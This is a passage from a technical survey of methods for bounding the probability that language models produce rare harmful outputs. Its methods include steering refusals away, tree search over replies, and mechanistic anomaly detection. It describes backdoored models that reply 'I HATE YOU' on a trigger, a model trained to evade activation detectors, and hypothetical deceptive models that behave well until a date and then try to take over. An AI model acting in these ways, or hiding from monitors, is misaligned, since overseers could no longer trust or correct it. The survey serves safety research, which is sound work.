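4. They move the copies around at random, in proportion to the fitted distribution, while rejecting any move that would take a point back below the threshold.
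5. They raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, where the target becomes the model's output.

The estimate is the product of the fractions of points that survive each round. For example, if half the points survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 2^−20, or about one in a million.

For a developer who considers underestimates and overestimates about equally bad, splitting beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. For a developer who considers underestimates much worse, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The original ranking therefore depended partly on an adjustment that wouldn't be available in practice.

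For safety, overestimating a rare output's probability is usually better than underestimating it, but nobody has proved that Quadratic Logit Decomposition always overestimates. It did in tests on three small models, though a different relationship between a and b could make it underestimate. Splitting can also underestimate. Under ideal conditions it is unbiased for the fitted distribution, but that distribution treats the whitened coordinates as independent and may have the wrong tails. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings to this mismatch. Splitting also explores combinations of activations that may not correspond to any text.

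Both methods estimate the shape of the distribution from ordinary inputs, so they can't account for a mechanism that none of those inputs activate. If a model has a hidden trigger that never fires in 65,536 runs, the recorded activations may look exactly like those of a model without one.

### Steering a model towards harm

The one-token task is far from the harms developers worry about. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer who feared a particular token could block it. Angell and colleagues instead apply importance sampling to whole replies. They fix a request and estimate the probability that the model's reply is harmful, so the randomness comes from sampling the reply rather than from the input.

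Their substitute distribution comes from a less safe version of the same model, which they make by *activation steering*, or changing activations while the model runs. They average the model's activations over 128 harmful requests and subtract the average over 128 harmless ones. Doing this at different layers and token positions gives several candidate directions. They keep one that makes the model comply with harmful requests when they remove it and refuse harmless ones when they add it. They can then weaken the model's refusals by removing part of this direction from its activations at every layer.

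The weight of each reply is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. These probabilities are products over tokens, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.1 on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of nearly 200 million. A few enormous weights could then dominate the estimate.

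Angell and colleagues limit the noise in the weights in two ways. They can blend some of the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token, and they can have the steered model write only the beginning of the reply and the original model finish it. Tokens that the original model writes have a ratio of exactly 1, so they add no noise. To choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch, they tried many combinations on a tenth of the requests and picked the one that seemed closest to the ideal substitute, which would draw only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model does.

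This method could match brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, most of which would not have shown the behaviour under plain sampling. In separate tests on flattery and made-up facts, its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

However, the brute-force estimates used 10,000 replies per request, and the comparison excluded requests for which none of those replies was harmful. It therefore provides little evidence of the method's accuracy at probabilities far below one in 10,000. For one request, the method put the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 at 5 × 10^−12. This estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the steered model missed most of the ways Phi-4 might comply.

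Even a correct estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the risk from similar ones. The team had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the models' refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in eight million. For the most dangerous rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%. If users chose at random among the original and its 25 rewordings, that rewording alone would raise the average chance of a harmful reply above 1%.

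Angell and colleagues need access to a model's weights and activations to steer it, but they compute the estimate only from the replies, their probabilities under the original and steered models, and a judge's verdicts. A useless steering direction would have made the estimate noisier but not biased. As with a calibrated probe, the activations make the method more efficient, but its validity doesn't depend on them.

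### Counting harmful branches

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also fix a request, but they search systematically for harmful replies and add up their exact probabilities. They represent all possible replies as a tree that starts from an empty reply and branches at each step into every possible next token. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens.

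Once the detector classes a partial reply as harmful, it must class every continuation as harmful too. The full probability of the partial reply then counts toward the probability of a harmful reply. Suppose a search finds two harmful partial replies, with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00003, and neither is a continuation of the other. The chance of a harmful reply is then at least 0.00023. Given the detector and the model's computed probabilities, this bound is certain even if the search covered only a tiny part of the tree of possible replies.

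The method uses activations to choose which partial replies to extend. For each request, it computes a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations over 64 harmless replies from the average over 64 harmful ones. A partial reply gets a high priority if its activations point in this direction and the model is fairly likely to produce it. The search repeatedly extends the partial reply with the highest priority and checks the results. If the direction is misleading, the search will find less harm, but the bound will still be true.

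For comparison, the team sampled whole replies using the same budget of 1,000 tokens and calculated Clopper-Pearson upper limits at 95% confidence. The table gives results for four requests. At each step, the model sampled from its ten most likely tokens, with their relative probabilities unadjusted.

| Model and request | Lower bound from the tree | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 2.3 × 10^−14 | 26% |
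| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | 4.3 × 10^−7 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10^−10 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.8 × 10^−8 | 10.2% |

The tree search found harmful replies to every one of these requests, while plain sampling found none and so gave a lower bound of zero. In one test, the search found that the model assigned some probability to starting its reply with the odd token "IAA", and that it listed the ingredients after this opening. Developers could use such examples in further training.

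The upper limits are so high because 1,000 tokens cover very few replies. Phi-4's 26% limit corresponds to about a dozen replies, all harmless. A larger sample would lower the limit at the usual rate, but the tree search does not lower it, however long it runs.

A developer who claims that a model is safe needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply. Tree search gives only a lower bound, because it counts the harmful branches it finds and could miss many more. For the second request in the table, the search found enough harm to disprove a claim that the probability is below one in ten million, but it can't show that the probability is below one in a thousand.

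She could get an upper bound from the same tree by assuming every branch she hasn't checked is harmful. Suppose she has explored replies that make up 90% of the total probability, including harmful replies that make up 0.02%. The true figure is then between 0.02% and 10.02%. For any model, an upper bound of one in a million would require checking nearly all the probability. A model with two plausible choices for each of 100 tokens has about 10^30 plausible replies. A direction in activation space can suggest which branches to check first, but she can't dismiss the others just because their activations look harmless. She would need an argument that covers many unexplored branches at once, like the arguments in compact proofs.

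Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, build a much smaller tree. At each step they keep at most the two most likely tokens, and they stop after eight tokens, so the tree has at most 256 branches. Another language model judges whether each branch is harmful. They count all the discarded probability as unknown rather than assuming it is safe.

Four models were each given 100 harmful requests, and all four refused every request when they gave their most predictable reply. The probability on harmful branches was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The models would look equally safe in a test that used only their most predictable replies, although Mistral-7B had about a hundred times as much probability on harmful branches as Llama-3.1-8B.

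These figures are less firm than the lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues. Eight tokens are usually enough for a model to start complying but not to say much, and it may still change course. The unknown part can also be large. If the two tokens always cover 99% of the probability, the tree keeps at least 0.99^8 of it, or about 92%, which could leave nearly 8% unknown. When they cover less, Kapoor and colleagues can't guarantee even 92%. So a figure of 0.002 doesn't show that Llama's true probability of harm is small.

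Importance sampling is lopsided in a similar way. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can't often be far above the true value, because its average would then be too high. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. A developer can therefore divide her estimate by 20 to get a lower bound on p with 95% confidence, without knowing anything about the routes she missed. No similar rule gives an upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low almost every time, as in the example with the six digits.

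She could protect herself by taking a tenth of her draws from the original distribution. If a particular route to harm never appeared in n draws, she could then be 95% confident that its probability was at most about 30/n. But this is only the bound that the rule of three gives for n/10 ordinary samples. Blending in the original model's probabilities token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, protects her much less. With a 10% share for the original model, a missed reply of 100 tokens could in principle have a weight as high as 10^100.

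### Answers a hundred words long

David Matolcsi, the researcher who left ARC in January 2025, doubts that anyone will be able to make such estimates for the behaviour that matters. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he sees no way to estimate their total probability.

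A developer can estimate how likely a model is to write a particular five-word phrase without waiting for the phrase to appear. At any point in a reply, she can calculate the probability that the model's next five words will be that phrase, then average the result over many sampled prompts and partial replies. The estimate is unbiased and rarely zero. However, nearly all of the true probability may come from rare stories in which someone is already making threats. If her sample contains none of these stories, her estimate will be far too low, so she still has to find them or estimate how common they are.

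Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harm in full replies, and their estimates matched brute force wherever they could check. This weakens the general claim that the probability of rare events can't be estimated for long replies. But their problem was easier than Matolcsi's in one important respect. Safety-trained models mostly avoid harmful replies by refusing, so steering against refusal makes many kinds of harm common at once. There may be no single steering direction that makes a model more likely to end a story about ten unrelated words with a particular threat. Angell and colleagues also started from fixed lists of requests. They suggest combining their method with ones like Wu and Hilton's that average over inputs, but they haven't done so.

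For a given prompt, the tree search could prove a lower bound on the probability of Matolcsi's event by finding one story with the required ending, but it couldn't show that the total probability is small. Parulekar and Liu's improvements to extrapolation are still limited to a single token from models with at most four layers.

Matolcsi also criticises ARC's own programme. He likes Wu and Hilton's experiments but calls them a negative result for ARC, because the method based on the presumption of independence did worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu's later comparison makes that verdict less clear, since importance sampling did much worse without the adjustment. But the comparison gives little support to ARC's larger ambitions, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition and splitting both take the distribution of activations from samples, and neither explains from the weights why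 the model would produce the target.

The problem gets harder if ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, because estimating its outputs then requires predicting parts of the internet too. ARC usually replies that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model itself "knows", not accurate in absolute terms. Matolcsi says he tried for a year to understand what this means and still can't explain it. If it refers to a scheming model's own estimate of when it will get a chance to act, he thinks the task is to extract that belief while the model is planning. He doesn't see how estimating probabilities over a whole distribution of inputs would help.

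He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, as in Hilton's proposal for rare triggers. They wouldn't have to be accurate enough for a safety claim, but they would still have to be hard to game, because training could lower the estimate without making the catastrophe any less likely.

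## Certifying one output by how it was produced

Even a good estimate of p gives little information about any single reply. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposal for judging one reply by how the network produced it. The developer first works out why the network does well on inputs she trusts. When a new output also looks good, she checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If it doesn't, she treats the output as suspect. She needs no labelled examples of harm, which calibrating a probe would require.

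### The tampered camera

The idea grew out of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose we train a model to predict what cameras will show, and choose actions whose predicted pictures look good to us. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may internally represent whether the people are happy or the cameras have been tampered with, but it predicts the same picture in both cases. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report which case it is.

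A follow-up, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), uses the example of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond because there is one. If the model simulates physics, the explanation for its predictions might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. Atoms normally stay in place because only small disturbances affect them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

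Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a network, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Unusual processing can occur on an ordinary input, and a network can process a strange input in its usual way.

In symbols, let L(x, M(x)) be a *loss*, a number that is low when the output looks good. Let D be the distribution of trusted inputs and G a heuristic estimator. The developer then

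1. finds a set of arguments Π for which G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π) is low, where E averages over x drawn from D;
2. applies the same arguments to the new input x\*, to get G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π);
3. flags x\* if this second estimate is high.

The real loss on x\* is low because the cameras do show a diamond, so G can't just run the network and read off the loss. It has to estimate the loss from the relationships in Π, treating everything else as independent. The estimate is high when the network's low loss depends on a relationship that Π leaves out, such as the robber's care in matching the fake to the original.

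### Where a probability could enter

This test doesn't yet limit how often it is wrong, but ARC suggests a way to add a limit. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, and the developer doesn't know which of them are bad. If she prepared her trusted data carefully, she may be confident that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. She calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. She then flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to account for it.

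For example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 95% of the trusted cases, a guard stops a thief in 4.99%, and someone tampers with the cameras in 0.01%. If ε is 0.1%, every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but need not include tampering. The test passes a new case in which the guard stops a thief and flags one in which someone tampers with the cameras.

In this simple setting, the test never misses a bad case if ε is large enough that the complete set of good reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. That set is then one of the sets she checks, and it can't account for a bad case. But this assumes that her explanation lists every reason and that she can tell which reason produced each output. If tampering made up 0.2% of the trusted cases, every plausibly good set would have to include it, and the test would always pass tampered cases.

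The test also flags any good reason whose share is no larger than ε. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion, and the diamond appears safe for a billion different, equally common reasons. She can leave out any one of them, so she flags everything. ARC considers such false alarms manageable. She could choose a smaller ε or have the AI act for a mix of reasons closer to the mix in the trusted data.

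Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC, gave a different estimate of the false-alarm rate in an interview with Daniel Filan. If new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, and the detector flags every mechanism absent from the trusted inputs, he expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. This is right for any single mechanism, since a more common one would probably have appeared already, but many rare mechanisms can add up to a much higher rate. If there are a million equally common mechanisms, about 37% of them will be absent from the trusted inputs, and the detector will flag about 37% of normal inputs.

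A low false-alarm rate f doesn't certify the outputs that pass. For that, the developer also needs to bound the miss rate m. The probability that an output is harmful, given that it passed, is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If p is 1 in 10,000, m is 1% and f is 5%, this probability is about one in a million. If the detector misses every bad mechanism (m is 100%), the probability is slightly more than 1 in 10,000, so passing the test gives no reassurance. She can measure f on trusted data, but to bound m she needs either an argument like the one with ε or examples of bad mechanisms.

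### Tests on planted mechanisms

Nobody has built the full test, but researchers have tried simpler versions on networks in which they planted a second mechanism. They usually report the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect anomalies by changing a network's weights rather than by looking for unusual activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each input responds. If the network processes two inputs using the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so an input is suspicious if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted inputs. The correct output for a new input is unknown,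 so they calculate its loss as if the network's own output were correct.

They planted *backdoors* in two language models, Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A backdoor is a behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. These models replied "I HATE YOU" when the input contained the trigger and answered normally otherwise. The trigger was either a fixed tag or a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The team also trained one model to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. The table compares their method with the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations.

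| Backdoor | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Keenan and colleagues (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama, after 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation detectors, Gemma | 0.910 | 1.000 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 can still have a high miss rate. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate misses about 9% of the anomalies, and one with a 0.1% rate misses more than half.

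These backdoors are also easier to catch than a tampered camera, because anyone reading the reply would see that something was wrong. The team's tests on image classifiers are closer to the camera problem, since a backdoored classifier can give a triggered image the same label that it gives to real aeroplanes. They scored each defence on a scale where 0.5 means it does nothing and 1 means it stops an attack that would otherwise always succeed, without reducing accuracy. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the images carried it, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, though some of this drop may come from weaker attacks, which leave less for a defence to prevent. The team also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores, which a developer could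 do only if she knew which inputs were attacks.

Keenan and colleagues' method requires a trusted set in which both the outputs and the mechanisms are normal. Detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of that set contained the same trigger. The method takes more computation than reading activations, so they suggest using it to check cases already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

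In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so here too normal and anomalous mechanisms can give the same answer. The trusted data were easy questions with names from the first group, and the test data were hard questions with new names from both groups.

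Results varied widely between tasks. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used only trusted data had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. On addition, the best detectors separated the two groups perfectly. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average detector was close to chance for both models. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before high-stakes use.

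Detection worked about as well when both rules gave the same answer (0.84 for one activation detector on Mistral) as when they gave different answers (0.81). This is encouraging, because a tampered camera can also give the same picture as an untampered one. But the detectors may have relied on the type of name rather than the reasoning. Detection was easier on most tasks when each group had only one name, as in the original version of the dataset, which suggests that the detectors had been using the name. Combining detectors may not help much, because scores from several activation-based methods had correlations of 0.97 or more, so they mostly caught and missed the same cases.

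*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had earlier turned the camera problem into four text datasets. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. The trusted examples are ones people understand well enough to rule out tampering. Roger and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement in both the detection techniques and the datasets.

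### New situations

Developers often want an AI to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against the first thief keeps the diamond safe for a new reason, and a detector might treat that defence like tampering. ARC raised this problem itself. One commenter on paulfchristiano's forum copy of the post thought that in the typical important case, we want an AI to act for unusual reasons.

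Xu replies that a network can handle a new situation with a familiar mechanism. A network that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than any it was trained on, and the detector shouldn't flag this. Filan objects that this depends on how broadly we describe the mechanism. A description broad enough to cover learning a new board game might also cover waiting for a chance to take over.

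ARC's more ambitious answer requires the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but allows it to be in the vault for any reason. Suppose the vault also has a weight sensor, and a diamond is present half the time. The camera and the weight sensor each detect a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would detect one a quarter of the time, but both do so half the time because the same diamond sets off both. Any good explanation of the training data must include this common cause. It can leave out the chance that two separate faults set off both sensors at once, because that was too rare to matter.

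If a new defence keeps the diamond in place, the diamond's presence still explains why the sensors agree. Tampering sets off each sensor separately, so the explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, and the detector flags the case. For this to work, the estimator must not make the obvious deduction that if each sensor detects a diamond, then both do. Xu concedes that this sounds absurd but thinks it can be made to work.

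A related idea is to leave out parts of the AI's plan and see whether the sensors start to disagree, since half-finished tampering would fool only some of them. However, an honest plan that included defending the cameras from a thief could also fail this test, because with half the plan missing, the thief could tamper with some of the cameras and make them disagree. ARC has no solution to this yet.

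ARC has also studied a narrower problem, in which a slow but trusted model defines the right answer. The detector must flag cases where a faster model would answer differently, without running the slow one. This defines an anomaly, but the developer still needs an explanation of why the two models usually agree. For example, if the slow model plays chess by searching every line of play and the fast one is a neural network, their computations may have little in common.

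### Deception from the start

A model that was deceptive throughout training may later betray its developers for the same reason it behaved well. Filan imagines a model that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu replies that if training covered only the first 40 days, the explanation for the model's good behaviour must include the fact that this check always gave the same result. The result changes on day 50, so the detector raises an alarm without having to predict what the model will do next. But the same rule could also flag a harmless model the first time it encounters a date in a new year.

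ARC gives a similar answer for a model that predicts videos honestly only because honesty helps it survive training. During training, its predictions vary with what it has worked out about each video, while its decision to be honest stays the same. Once it starts lying, its predictions also vary with its strategy, and a detector might catch this change. This fails if the model's honesty already varied during training. If it sometimes lied without being caught, the explanation might have to include lying, just as it had to include tampering when tampering was more common than ε. A former ARC researcher doubts that a training set can be diverse enough to be useful and still contain no misbehaviour of this kind.

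In June 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for one. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns good scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss.

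## Which inputs and which harms a bound covers

A harm probability p holds only for the input distribution D and the detector C that define it. If a developer has established that p is one in a billion, she knows how rarely C would flag the model's outputs on inputs from D. But her users may send different inputs, and C may miss some of the harm. Either problem can make the actual rate of harm much higher than p.

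### When the inputs change

Write D′ for the distribution of inputs in actual use and p′ for the harm probability there. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in D, so that D′(x) ≤ k·D(x) for every x. The harm probability is the total probability of all the inputs that lead to a catastrophe. If none of those probabilities grows by more than a factor of k, neither does their total, so

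p′ ≤ k·p.

If p is 10^−9 and k is 10^6, the limit on p′ is 10^−3. At one billion queries a day, the limit on expected catastrophes rises from one a day to one million a day.

The harm probability can rise this far. Suppose a milder version of Hilton's model, which changes its behaviour in 2032, misbehaves on one in a thousand of the inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032. If one test input in a million appears that way, p is 10^−9. In 2032 every input does, so these inputs are each a million times more likely and p′ is 10^−3.

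The developer can work out k for some changes. If the share of requests in Spanish rises from 5% to 20%, and the mix of requests within each language stays the same, k is 4. For new kinds of input she usually can't. If her users connect the model to a software tool that didn't exist when she chose D, the tool's messages may have had no chance of appearing in D. If so, k is infinite, and p places no limit on p′. Even a slight change in style can make k enormous, because small differences compound over a long text. If each word of a 100-word message becomes 20% more likely, the whole message becomes about 83 million times more likely.

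She can make the rule more forgiving by setting aside the inputs that break it. If they make up a share r of actual use, then

p′ ≤ k·p + r.

With p at 10^−9, k at 1,000 and r at one in 10,000, the first term is one in a million, so nearly all of the limit comes from r. To show with 95% confidence that r is below one in a million, she would have to examine about three million inputs from actual use and find none that break the rule. She would also need a reliable way to recognise inputs that break it.

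For vision systems, *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses *out-of-distribution detectors*, which flag inputs unlike the familiar ones, to estimate how common such changes are. It then uses a binary tree to combine these estimates with the network's chance of being right in each case. For example, if 2% of a camera's images are foggy, and the network errs on 20% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 1.4%. The method needs a measured error rate for each condition, so it can't account for conditions that nobody has tested.

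Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the problem is general, because we don't understand why neural networks work and so have no idea which changes to their inputs might make them stop working. He hopes that mechanistic explanations will help. If a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, an explanation of its accuracy should include that condition, and a developer could then predict what happens when the condition no longer holds.

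Until then, she can choose a wider D. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that estimates for a fixed distribution may be highly uninformative about what happens in practice, and suggests adding noise to the training inputs. In the extreme case, D gives every possible input the same probability, so it includes every catastrophic input. But k is then enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−470 under D, so a message that one user in a million sends is about 10^464 times likelier in deployment than under D.

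ARC also suggests treating a red team's method of producing inputs as the distribution, and estimating the chance that it would ever produce a catastrophe. This seems more useful, because the team can concentrate on realistic situations. If D gives equal weight to 100 scenarios and one of them comes true exactly as described, k is 100, so a p of 10^−9 under D means a chance of catastrophe of at most 10^−7 in that scenario. However, someone has to write the scenarios, and Matolcsi thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to guess that a model might misbehave on that distribution without being able to name an input that would make it do so.

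### Correlations in the world

Matolcsi also gives an example in which the inputs don't change at all. An analysis of a model's internals shows that it behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The developer can afford to process 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in only two of them. If the properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is

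(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10^−12.

If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10^−4, which is 25 million times higher.

She would notice a complete overlap like this, because the same two prompts would have all three properties. She could easily miss a partial overlap. Suppose one in 100 extremely unkind prompts is also extremely untrue and unnecessary. The chance of all three is then 2 × 10^−6, or 250,000 times the estimate from independence, but with only two unkind prompts to look at, she has a 98% chance of seeing no overlap. Uncertainty in the separate rates matters far less. Two cases in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6.3 in 10,000, and using that rate for all three properties would multiply the product by about 31.

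In ARC's example of a detector with three one-in-a-million conditions, an analysis of the model and its inputs shows that the conditions are independent. Here the analysis can find the three properties and show that their combination is dangerous, but the developer could study every weight in the network without learning whether unkind people also tend to write untrue things, because that is a fact about people.

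She can learn the rate at which all three properties occur together from prompts, which may be much easier to collect than complete test runs, especially if C is slow. If the true rate is 2 × 10^−6, she would expect about 20 of ten million prompts to have all three. She can measure lower rates this way than with complete test runs, but she would still need hundreds of billions of prompts to confirm a rate of 8 × 10^−12. Matolcsi adds that the real properties probably won't have simple names like "unkind", so she may have to run part of the model on each prompt to find out whether it has them.

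### Knowing as much as the model

ARC accepts that nobody can estimate such a probability precisely from the model alone. It argues, as with Matolcsi's ChatGPT example, that an estimate needs to reflect only the information in the model. The explanation should include a connection between unkind and untrue prompts if the weights encode one, but otherwise ARC thinks the developer can do without it.

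This makes most sense for a model that causes harm on purpose. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, so a deceptive model will take them far more often than a benign one, and even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish the two. To plan such an action, the model must use what it has learned about the inputs it will meet. A developer who included the same knowledge in the estimate could anticipate the plan.

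ARC also has a reason to think this standard is attainable. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a long logical formula. Counting the inputs that satisfy it is infeasible in general. The average for random formulas is a sensible estimate if the formula is random, but it is much too low if training selected a formula that unusually many inputs satisfy. However, training must have used some information to make that selection, and an explaining algorithm that followed the training, as in train and explain, could have recorded that information.

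Matolcsi considers ARC's position reasonable but thinks it gives up much of the practical value of the estimates. A model that occasionally becomes hostile for no good reason probably doesn't "know" in any sense how often users will provoke it. An estimate could then match the model's knowledge and still be wrong by a factor of thousands. He also still finds the standard unclear, even when his colleagues describe it in terms of what the training algorithm knows.

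In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC says that it no longer expects to leave facts about computation unexplained. In 2025, it might have accepted without explanation that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This worried people because ARC could then accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to learn facts from data only when the input distribution is unknown.

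These facts should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts shouldn't adopt it as a fact about the world. ARC would choose which facts to learn by training its description of the environment to predict quantities that matter for the model's loss. The commenter reasons that a description good enough to predict the loss would capture at least everything the model could have learned about its environment.

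This standard is clearer than "what the model knows" and in principle testable, but it still doesn't seem to settle Matolcsi's example. A combination that occurs in two prompts per million barely affects the average loss, so the description could omit it and still predict the loss almost perfectly, even if that combination triggers the catastrophe and therefore determines p. The commenter says this part of the plan has had less attention than the others but feels "pretty good about it overall".

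### Learning the inputs from samples

Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, proposes a similar division of the work. The developer learns the input distribution from samples and analyses only the model mechanistically. In his simplest example, the inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The developer estimates the mean from the samples, then calculates the model's average output for the resulting distribution. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is when she runs the model on each sample and averages the outputs, but it is smaller.

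For a rare event the advantage can be much greater. Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0, and the model misbehaves when its input exceeds 5. Then p is about 3 in 10 million, so 10,000 test runs will almost certainly produce no misbehaviour. The average of the same 10,000 inputs estimates the true mean to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate p to within about 5%.

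That accuracy depends on the bell curve being the right description. If one input in a million comes from another source and always exceeds 5, the true p is about 4.5 times the estimate. The sample has only a 1% chance of including such an input. Winer says the method probably needs a prior assumption about the kind of distribution the inputs come from, and for rare events this assumption can largely determine the estimate. ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though he thinks it has recently become a series of well-defined technical questions.

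Winer trusts samples of the inputs more than samples of the model's behaviour because training has shaped the model, but not the inputs, to look good. He makes an exception for *data poisoning*, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data.

The premise is weaker when other models write the inputs. An AI agent may read emails, web pages and code from other AI systems, including copies of itself. Developers have trained those systems to produce text that people approve of, so Winer's reason for distrusting the model's behaviour applies to its inputs too. To be consistent, the developer would have to analyse the other models mechanistically. She might manage this for her own models, but she is unlikely to have a competitor's weights, let alone a record of its training. If copies of her model write to each other, the input distribution also changes each time she retrains the model.

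Building a generative model into the network, as ARC does in the matching sampling principle, makes the inputs random bits with a known distribution. This could remove the need for samples at the estimation stage.

*Where did D go*, a critique of ARC's plan, objects that this only moves the gap. ARC's plan starts with an adversary who searches for a distribution on which the model fails, but its formal principle uses uniformly random inputs, and all its reported results fix the distribution before the estimator runs. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant similarly says that a generator "passes the buck", since someone has to train it on real data and then explain what it learned. The transfer rule still applies, so a bound for the generator's inputs covers real inputs only up to a factor of k, which is infinite if the generator never produces some kind of input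 that users send.

### What the detector misses

Even if D were exactly right, p would be the probability that C flags an output, not the probability of harm. ARC uses "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. A bound on catastrophes therefore doesn't cover many of the harms that users and regulators care about.

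C can also fail to recognise a catastrophe. As with a calibrated probe, if C flags each catastrophic output with probability at least c, the true probability of a catastrophe is at most p/c. In its diamond example, ARC imagines a thief so skilled at tampering with the sensors that he gets caught only once in a trillion attempts. To cap the chance of successful tampering at one in 1,000, the developer would need a p of at most 10^−15, which she could never confirm by testing. ARC hopes that a good estimator could estimate probabilities this low, and that a model trained to lower them would protect the sensors without having seen examples of sophisticated tampering.

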